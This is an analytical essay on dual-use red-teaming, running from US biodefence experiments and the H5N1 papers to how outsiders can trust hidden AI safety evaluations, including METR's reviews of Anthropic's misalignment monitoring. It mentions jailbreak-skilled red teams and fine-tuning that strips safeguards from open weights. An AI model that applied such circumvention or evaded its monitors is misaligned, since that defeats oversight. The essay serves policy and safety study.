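On September 4, 2001, a week before the attacks on New York and Washington, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested biological threats:

- In Project Clear Vision, a contractor for the CIA built a small bomb to a Soviet design and tested it with harmless microbes.
- In Project Bacchus, a Defense Department agency investigated whether someone could set up an anthrax factory with commercial equipment without any government noticing. It also used harmless microbes.
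- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified, to see whether the American vaccine would work against it.

The Bush administration maintained that all three complied with the treaty because their purpose was defensive. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark (2006) argues that the bomb probably did not comply. The treaty lets countries keep biological agents for peaceful purposes, but its ban on weapons "designed" for hostile use has no such exception. Enemark compares the bomb to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, has said they never meant to let countries build delivery devices for defence. American criminal law, by contrast, exempts "peaceful" delivery systems,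 which may be why officials believed the project was legal.

Enemark finds Project Jefferson easier to defend because the Russian scientists had already published their work, so the threat was known. One weakness of his analysis, which he acknowledges, is that everything public about the three projects seems to come from the same group of journalists.

The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. Tucker argues that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same work. Enemark found a real case of this double standard. In 2005 the State Department cited published Chinese military research on airborne microbes as evidence that China had kept part of a weapons programme, while an American biodefence centre was planning research on similar subjects.

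It is harder to show that suspicion of this kind has ever started a weapons programme. The best candidate is the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet defector Ken Alibek later recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of the announcement. Enemark suggests that the Soviet Union may have expanded its programme because it expected the Americans to cheat. But the Americans had by then stopped making biological weapons and were doing their defensive research largely in the open. The case therefore supports the claim that suspicion is dangerous, but casts some doubt on Tucker's hope that openness would remove it.

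### The dispute over biodefence experiments

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Before the attacks, the government was spending $414 million a year on civilian biodefence. By 2005 it was requesting about $7.6 billion. Part of the money went to a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, set up to work out which biological threats most needed a defence.

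Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, argue that such a centre needs to run experiments. The officials who assess biological threats often have unclear or late information, and advances in biology keep adding to the possible dangers, which are already too many for any government to prepare for. Laboratory data would show which dangers are real, so governments could spend their money on those and stop preparing for weapons that don't work. Petro and Carus add the condition that such a programme will probably need "strict administrative guidelines and procedures" to keep it within the law, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007).

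The centre's early work gives their argument some support. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, reports that its analysts ranked 28 human pathogens, tried to support every assertion with published research, and found that some claims experts accepted had no published basis. The centre's research also revealed a threat to the American water supply, which the government addressed by quietly changing a technical standard. The water story seems to come from an unnamed official, and Okutani does not say whether finding the weakness required dangerous experiments or only analysis.

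The critics were reacting to a February 2004 slide presentation in which the centre's deputy director listed the centre's tasks as "acquire, grow, modify, store, stabilize, package, disperse". In *Biodefense crossing the line*, Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) warned that other countries might see such work as a threat to the treaty. Leitenberg went further in an interview with Goodman. He couldn't see what the centre needed to learn about packaging and dispersal that wasn't already known from the old American weapons programme, and he thought even detailed computer modelling of production methods crossed the line.

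Anthony Fauci, who then directed the government's infectious-disease institute, called these worries overblown. He said the Soviet Union had made anthrax in industrial quantities and trained people to do so, whereas the United States trained people to make countermeasures. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the threat-analysis office at the Department of Homeland Security, said the centre would not make microbes more dangerous for "what-if type studies". But he said it might have to test a more dangerous microbe if validated information showed that somebody else had probably made one.

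Tucker objected to creating new pathogens in order to study them. Terrorists' known efforts were crude, so researchers would be assuming abilities that terrorists didn't have. Defenders were also unlikely to guess which of many possible modifications an enemy would choose, because analysts tend to expect enemies to think as they do. A new pathogen could also leak, most likely through a trusted insider. Tucker wanted the president to renounce such work publicly. He would still have allowed scientists to test drugs and vaccines against an engineered pathogen that another country had already made, if several agencies reviewed each case and the president then approved it.

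Parker's policy and Tucker's exception are close. Both would rule out inventing new threats but allow work on a threat that an enemy probably already has. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who decides whether the evidence of the enemy's work is good enough. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed its own projects, and Tucker thought no agency with a budget at stake should do that.

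By July 2007 the department's review group had met four times and considered hundreds of projects, so most can't have received much discussion, although the rules required a full briefing and members' signatures for the most sensitive ones. Okutani praises the amount of internal scrutiny but notes that people outside the government still knew little about the centre's work. A council of outside scientists reviewed that work and could raise concerns, but had no authority to recommend changes.

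### What earlier threat research produced

The United States made its first assessment of biological threats in 1942. According to Okutani, the scientists had little information about enemy programmes, so they relied on what seemed technically possible. They wrongly assumed that Germany had a programme and that Japan, which was using much cruder weapons, was working on the same ones as the Americans. The American programme cost more than $44 million during the war and continued until 1969. By then, the country had an arsenal of biological weapons but few usable medical defences against them.

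The only successful vaccine of the war was an improved one against rinderpest, a cattle disease. The American and Canadian scientists who developed it began with defence and considered the virus's potential as a weapon only afterwards. Okutani concludes that uncertainty leads governments to overreact, and that scientists who assume their enemies see the same possibilities they do may create dangers that nobody else had thought of.

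A later case supports both sides. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated the Australian mousepox experiment and found a combination of drugs that protected mice against the modified virus. This helped defence, and the virus was not a new threat because the Australians had already published their result. The team then made the same kind of change to a related virus that can infect people. Enemark reports that many scientists questioned whether this step was useful or wise.

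The anthrax letters are the most uncomfortable evidence about insiders. In 2008 the government accused Bruce Ivins, a leading Army biodefence scientist who died before any trial, of sending them. Harris (2008) wrote that genetic analysis had traced the powder to a formulation first made at the Army's biodefence centre. If the government was right, the attack that prompted most of the new spending came from inside the biodefence programme. One case can't show how often insiders carry out attacks, but more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous microbes by June 2004, and background checks will not identify everyone who is dangerous.

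### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached much the same conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded both. Although neither was a red-team exercise, both created a danger to learn how close it was to arising naturally.

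The danger was plausible because H5N1 often kills the people it infects but seldom spreads between them. Lewis and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's count of 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases since 2003, or 53%. They compare this with the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5%. The true rate for H5N1 is probably lower than 53% because mild cases often go unconfirmed.

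In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of the papers submitted to them. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) attributes the decision to fears of bioterrorism and of an accidental release. Butler and Ledford (2012), in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*, explain that publishing the details could lead to an accident because it might encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, giving the viruses more chances to escape.

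The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board had considered clearer manuscripts, further advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information. New evidence may well have justified the change, but the public couldn't check the evidence that remained confidential.

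Six of the 18 voting members still disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper after hearing that evidence. By then, the scientists had made the viruses and described some of the results at a conference, so the board could influence only how far the details spread.

Opponents thought the scientists had created a risk rather than reduced one. Supporters replied that public-health laboratories needed to know which genetic changes to watch for in wild bird flu. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. Evidence could narrow it by showing whether watching for those changes has given health agencies earlier warnings or better vaccines than they would otherwise have had. If it has not done so since 2012, the benefit was smaller than the supporters expected.

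Influenza researchers had paused this kind of work during the dispute. The pause mostly ended once new policies required officials to vet proposals before funding them. Vetting proposals first was sensible because refusing to fund an experiment prevents all three dangers, while censoring its results can only limit the spread of knowledge.

### Forty thousand molecules

The organisers of an international security conference asked an American company that uses AI to find new drugs to talk about how people could misuse its technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how a thought experiment then became a computer demonstration. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the company's software generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

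The demonstration took place on a computer, so it could not accidentally release a poison. It also fell well short of a weapon, since it could not establish that all the molecules would be as toxic as the software predicted, or that anyone could make them. The danger was that people would learn from the published result that such a list of molecules was possible, even if the company deleted its own.

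The warning also had value. Khan and Thorat use the case to show that the people who build and use such tools had not imagined this misuse. The publication was worthwhile if developers learned more from it than attackers did, but nobody has measured what either group learned.

Other sponsors can learn from how the exercise grew. A thought experiment doesn't seem to need a safety review, but once this one had produced a list of 40,000 molecules, it was too late for one. The speakers probably needed far fewer molecules to make their point, and a reviewer at the start could have asked how many.

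### The DNA ordering test

Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, led the team that ordered DNA for ricin and the 1918 influenza virus. Suppliers in the United States and abroad filled the orders, including some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to Khan and Thorat, the consortium replied that the system had worked as intended.

That reply may be reasonable, even though most suppliers had sent the DNA. Suppliers check the customer as well as the order, and they have good reason to trust a biosecurity researcher. Whether a stranger placing the same orders could have succeeded depends on whether the suppliers sent the DNA because they trusted the customer's credentials or because they didn't recognise it.

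A second test could distinguish between these explanations by placing matching orders through a well-known laboratory and an unknown customer. The researchers and suppliers would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, or they could have the same argument again. This test would involve more deception than the first, and someone trustworthy would have to receive the parcels.

The original test carried little risk of starting an epidemic, since DNA is not a live virus and the team did not intend to make one. Because the FBI knew about the test, investigators were also less likely to mistake the researchers for criminals. But the FBI could know about a test without reviewing its safety. Khan and Thorat recommend formal legal and ethical review as well as law enforcement involvement, and they note that experts have not agreed on how much risk such a test may carry.

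### What safer tests leave out

A sponsor can often learn much of what it needs without creating the danger. Zhang and Gronvall, who want more red-teaming of biological threats, propose adding analytical tools to a British Ministry of Defence framework in which people think through an attack from the enemy's side. This requires no new pathogen. It may also reduce the mirror-imaging that worries Tucker, provided the people playing the enemy don't all have the same training as the defenders. But Zhang and Gronvall acknowledge that realistic and affordable models of biological agents are hard to build, and Petro and Carus want experiments to fill that gap.

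The main substitutes leave different things unmeasured:

| Substitute | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paper study | Whether an attack seems possible from existing knowledge | Practical steps that are harder or easier than they look |
| Tabletop exercise | Whether people know their jobs and would make good decisions | Whether the equipment works, and how people behave when tired or frightened |
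| Computer study | Whether software recognises a threat | Whether the threat would work outside the computer |
| Benign proxy | Whether a defence detects or stops a harmless substitute | Any way in which the real danger behaves differently |

A benign proxy is a harmless substitute that lets testers measure a danger without creating it. In a mock assault, for example, lasers stand in for bullets. Good proxies are harder to find in biology, because scientists may not know which differences between the proxy and the real hazard matter.

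The Paraphrase Project left open whether its redesigned toxins would still be poisonous, and making them to find out would have been dangerous. In the laboratory study that Wittmann and colleagues cite in their follow-up, Ikonomova and colleagues instead tested AI-redesigned versions of harmless proteins to see whether they still worked. A toxin might be more or less likely than a harmless protein to keep working after redesign, but testing several unrelated proteins reduces this uncertainty, because if they all respond alike, toxins probably do too.

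Khan and Thorat warn that low-risk exercises may miss critical problems. Using harmless substitutes also does more to prevent accidents than to allay suspicion. Project Bacchus used only harmless microbes, but Enemark considers its legality questionable because the factory could have produced real anthrax.

Stopping an exercise early can sometimes provide the evidence without the hazard. The GAO investigators who bought radioactive material refused the deliveries, which was enough to show that the suppliers would sell it to them. A test of DNA suppliers could do the same if one or two managers at each supplier acted as a control team and intercepted the parcel. But more people would then know about the test, and one of them might warn the staff.

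Checking predictions against past events is safer still because it endangers nobody, and it costs little. Okutani pointed out in 2007 that the Department of Homeland Security had not compared its model of bioterrorism with real cases, such as those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

A government can also reduce its need to predict particular threats. Tucker recommends drugs that work against many microbes, and the capacity to develop a treatment for a new one within weeks or months. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, much faster than any earlier vaccine but still too slow to save millions of people. The strategy looks more realistic now than it did in 2004, though governments still need to know what to prepare for.

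### A calculation that depends on one small number

Suppose an exercise has a 10% chance of prompting a repair that would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.01% chance of causing an accident that would kill 10 million people. The expected benefit is 100 lives saved (0.10 × 1,000), while the expected harm is 1,000 deaths (0.0001 × 10,000,000). The harm is ten times the benefit, so on these figures nobody should run the exercise.

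The result depends almost entirely on the 0.01% figure. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to ten and the exercise looks worthwhile. The break-even point is one in 100,000, so a sponsor has to know whether the risk is above or below that. A good safety record can't establish this, because it would take about 300,000 similar exercises without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below one in 100,000. The biodefence centre in Maryland had at most about 50 research projects under way in a year, and if it ran 50 such exercises a year, it would need 6,000 years to reach that number.

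Safety specialists can do better by breaking an accident into steps. They might estimate the chance that a worker gets infected, the chance that the infection leaves the building and the chance that it then spreads widely, using records of smaller accidents for the early steps. But the errors multiply, so if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true chance could be 125 times higher or lower than the 0.01%. The expected number of deaths could then be anywhere from eight to 125,000. Those extremes require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction, but much smaller errors would be enough to change the decision.

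In *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) discuss the policy on hazardous research that the US government issued during the bird flu dispute. They write that weighing the risks and benefits is probably the most complicated part of carrying out the policy, and they doubt that this problem has an easy solution.

People who favour dangerous exercises reply that the benefits can be just as large. If a weakness carries a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people, repairing it saves 100,000 expected lives. An exercise with a 10% chance of prompting that repair therefore saves 10,000 expected lives, far more than the 1,000 expected deaths it would cause. On this view, refusing to run the exercise also gambles with strangers' lives, and looks cautious only because nobody would blame the sponsor for an attack.

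Opponents answer that nobody can measure the 1% either, and that a sponsor who wants to run the exercise has a reason to exaggerate that figure. The risks also accumulate, since 100 exercises that each have a 0.01% chance of disaster have about a 1% chance of causing at least one. Other countries may also start similar programmes in response. Opponents further argue that the sponsor should count only the benefit that a safer test could not provide. If a benign proxy has an 8% chance of prompting the same repair, the dangerous version adds two percentage points, or 20 expected lives in the original example, which lowers the break-even risk to one in 500,000.

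The opponents' last argument seems to me the strongest, because it holds even if the supporters are right about the size of the threat.

It gives a sponsor good reason to try the safer tests first and to consider a dangerous one only if the safer tests do not answer a question that a real decision depends on.

For most exercises, the risk is easy to weigh against the benefit. If the worst plausible accident in a mock assault would kill five people and has a 0.01% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.0005 lives, which almost any useful finding would outweigh. The case for refusing an exercise altogether applies mainly to the few that could cause an epidemic or give many people the means to start one.

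Good evidence that an enemy already has a particular pathogen can change the answer even for those. An attack is then more likely, so a defence is worth more, and recreating the pathogen adds less new knowledge than inventing one would. But the chance of an accident stays the same, so the sponsor would still need to show why a harmless substitute could not answer the question.

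## Whether outsiders can rely on AI test results they cannot see

Testing whether an AI model would help with mass killing is usually safer than testing a virus, because a specialist can judge the model's advice without following it, so few people argue that developers shouldn't run these tests. The dispute is about whether outsiders have good reason to believe the results, since the evidence often contains the advice that the developer wants to keep from attackers.

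### What the tests decide

Developers and government institutes ask biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists to find out how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. The testers often use a version without the usual ones. If the model could help a great deal, the developer needs strong safeguards before releasing it. Specialists then attack those safeguards, and the developer decides whether to release the model, repair the safeguards first or limit who can use it.

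Specialists may question a model freely and judge its answers, or grade it on a fixed set of questions. Researchers can also run a controlled trial, which takes longer but comes closer to what people want to know. They give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare their results. They call the difference "uplift".

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave their testers the scores from its classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations into harmless and worrying ones. It also kept in touch with the testers daily at critical stages. The company found that long collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single test could. But this means the outsiders who know most about the weaknesses work closely with the company, and the public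 learns about their work mostly from the company.

Developers typically publish the general design of a test, some scores and a conclusion. They withhold the most dangerous questions, the model's answers and any method that defeated a safeguard. Secrecy also protects the test, because later models may learn the answers in training if the questions reach the internet. Their scores would then mean little, like those of a guard who had read the Y-12 test beforehand.

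### A planning study and a laboratory trial

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan imaginary biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Each team had up to seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task. Judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

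According to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, the plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only plans, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). Plans written with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored 0.56 points lower. An extra team, which knew how to get round models' refusals, wrote the highest-scoring plan. One team is too few to show whether that skill was the reason, but the result suggests that average users' scores may be a poor guide to what the most capable users can do.

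The study informed a general policy question, whether the models of the time made planning an attack easier. Those models are long obsolete, so the study is now of historical interest. Mouton and colleagues rightly withheld the plans, but they also referred to the models only by letters. Since there was no significant difference between the two, naming them would have given attackers little information and let other researchers repeat the work.

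Planning an attack is different from carrying out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a proxy. About half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off, and the rest had only the internet.

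Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

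Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated an average benefit of 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is unusually easy for outsiders to assess. Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance, had assessors judge success without knowing which group a participant was in, and reported the counts for each task. They summarised the participants' conversations with the models instead of publishing them. But researchers can repeat the trial only if the companies whose models it tests give them versions without classifiers. The result also covers only models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

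Evidence from inside the companies points to more danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". That statement doesn't identify the trials. They may have used newer models, easier tasks or more skilled participants than Hong and colleagues did. Each explanation would have different consequences for policy, but an outsider who has only Amodei's sentence can't tell which is right.

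### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall published weights, so releasing them is much like publishing a red team's report.

OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss as it feared an attacker would, making it as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained versions still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss might have increased biological capability slightly beyond what other open models offered. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b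 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. RAND had asked much the same question about government maps.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI withheld the retrained versions because publishing them would have saved an attacker the work of retraining the model.

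OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to release gpt-oss. It also designed the test and compared gpt-oss with another of its own models, which it had rated itself. But releasing the weights made the main claim checkable, because a well-funded laboratory can now retrain gpt-oss and see how dangerous it becomes. Outsiders can't do that with a model whose weights are secret. The check comes too late to prevent a mistake with gpt-oss, but it could show whether to trust OpenAI's method next time.

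### A nuclear safeguard built from secret knowledge

Nuclear weapons pose a special difficulty because the people who can recognise a dangerous answer are forbidden to explain why it is dangerous. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has the expertise and the secrets, while Anthropic has the model and its users' conversations, which it can't freely share with the agency.

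According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic and the Department of Energy had worked together for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that tries to distinguish, for example, a student's question about reactors from an attempt to learn about weapons. The classifier had to run on ordinary traffic at a private company, so it could not contain classified information.

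FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the agency drew up a list of warning signs. Such a list can help a company recognise a worrying conversation without revealing how a weapon works. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and NNSA specialists checked its verdicts.

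The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic has since deployed it on Claude's traffic, reports that it performs well there, and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The secret exercise therefore gave the public a working safeguard and an accuracy figure, but no account of what the government's specialists had managed to get from Claude.

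With about 300 prompts, sampling error alone means the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere between 93% and 98%. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If half the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, or 20,000 wrongly flagged conversations per million harmless ones. The artificial prompts may also be easier to classify than those of a real weapons engineer posing as a student.

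Even so, the case shows that experts can make secret knowledge useful without publishing it. An outsider can't check the list, but a second laboratory with cleared staff could write its own prompts, run them through the classifier and publish only the share it got right. This would test whether the 96% holds for prompts that Anthropic and the NNSA did not choose, without revealing any weapons secrets.

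### The examples METR could read

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has provided the clearest public evidence that withheld AI test results can change an outsider's judgement. The evidence concerns misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers never intended, but hidden evidence poses the same problem for biological tests.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The company published an edited version and gave METR the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"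 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models' behavior was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. The review was also fairly light, since it relied entirely on the company's internal report.

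METR found a similar gap in the part of the same report about AI speeding up AI research. Seikouri's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "Less than two" is true of 1.97, but most readers would not guess from it that the figure was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

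### How an honest redaction can mislead

Neither gap proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Suppose a company has 20 examples of its monitoring at work, including five failures. Those five would help an attacker most, so an honest security officer removes them and publishes the rest. Readers then see 15 successes and no failures, and the more thoroughly the officer removes sensitive examples, the better the company looks.

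A developer could largely correct this by publishing the totals. If it disclosed that it had removed five examples, all of them failures, readers would learn a great deal and the disclosure would give attackers very little help. It would also cause the developer some embarrassment, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when it is missing.

Readers should be more suspicious of a redaction if developers with nothing to hide rarely make the same one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of developers have weak monitoring and that 90% of those withhold their examples. If only 30% of developers with strong monitoring also withhold theirs, missing examples should raise a reader's estimate that the monitoring is weak from 50% to 75%. If 80% do, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Security redactions are common and often justified, so a redaction alone is weak evidence. The METR review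 is much stronger evidence because the reviewers read the missing material.

This is still evidence about only one company. If withheld material were equally likely to be better or worse than the public version, two independent gaps would both show the withheld material to be worse a quarter of the time, and these two gaps came from the same report. Anthropic also gave METR access and did not stop it from publishing the criticism. A developer that admits no reviewers may have a larger gap that outsiders don't know about, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is the worst offender just because its gaps were found.

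### What the law lets developers redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publicly summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

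The European Union's rules rely more on the regulator. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each of their most powerful models, unless national-security law requires redactions. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The summary may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

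A reader in California should therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why, but no official routinely receives the missing text. In Europe an official does receive it, but the code doesn't require the developer to explain each omission to the public. Combining the two requirements would add little work for developers, since those who operate in both places already have to prepare both documents.

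Neither set of rules would necessarily have prevented the monitoring gap. A developer can truthfully write "we removed examples for security reasons" without adding that the examples were worse than the rest. SB 53's redaction rules also don't seem to cover what a company removes from somebody else's report, such as METR's, because they apply to documents the developer itself publishes to comply with the law.

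### Why developers keep results secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some information because it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. In October it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

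METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The October review had been published uncut, even though its terms were worse and allowed a veto. The evaluators had seen far more for the November assessment, so there was more to remove. The redactions show that a right to publish conclusions does little to help readers check them.

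Anthropic explained that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Keeping this information secret may benefit the public, because a faster race might leave less time for safety, but it also keeps Anthropic ahead. Both reasons differ from the reason for hiding a biological test. A description of how a company trains its models faster doesn't help anyone spread a disease, so the strong case for secrecy about weapons doesn't automatically apply to it.

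On November 27, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

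The refusal is hard to justify solely by the danger of helping competitors, because a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. The committee might leak the material, and it is not Anthropic's regulator. But every year the NRC sends Congress a non-public account of weaknesses at nuclear plants, and that account would do far more harm in the wrong hands than a training method. Letting a few members and a technical adviser read the material in confidence would have been a reasonable compromise.

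Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a trusted evaluator's verdict isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves. Other companies could copy methods that work, and scientists could tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

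Cotra's argument is strongest for new and disputed measurements, such as tests of whether a model is hiding its aims, where an outsider may well spot a mistake. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can help someone make a known pathogen, because biologists have a fair idea of what a correct answer looks like. Publishing that answer would also cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible, and mentions that METR published its methods for one investigation but not its prompts or code.

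### Four ways to check a hidden result

Outsiders can gain some confidence in a result without seeing all the evidence, but the main remedies catch different mistakes:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted outside reviewers | A summary that is more favourable than the evidence | Whether the reviewers are independent and competent |
| Justified redactions | Missing material that matters to the conclusion | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
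| Thresholds published in advance | A developer redefining danger after seeing the result | Whether the test measures the danger at all |
| A repeat test by a second body | A faulty or lenient test | Mistakes that both bodies make |

Outside reviewers have the best record so far. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also judged the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Readers who saw only the company's conclusion would have accepted a correct claim without knowing that the report did not adequately support it.

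Reviewers also need to be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has close ties to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

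METR has published criticism, which suggests that it doesn't approve whatever it reads. But outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator softened its criticism to keep its access. Gyges is also right about authority, since the European Central Bank can refuse a bank the attestation it needs, whereas METR can only publish. If a public body chose the reviewers and the company had to accept them, that would remove most of the worry about revoked access. It would help less with social ties, because the people who understand these models well enough to review them mostly know one another.

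Explaining redactions takes little work, and METR already has a good format for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. In November, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can then see how much of the argument they are taking on trust. The format works only if the person who writes the statement has read the full text, as METR had for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it received both the full and redacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report.

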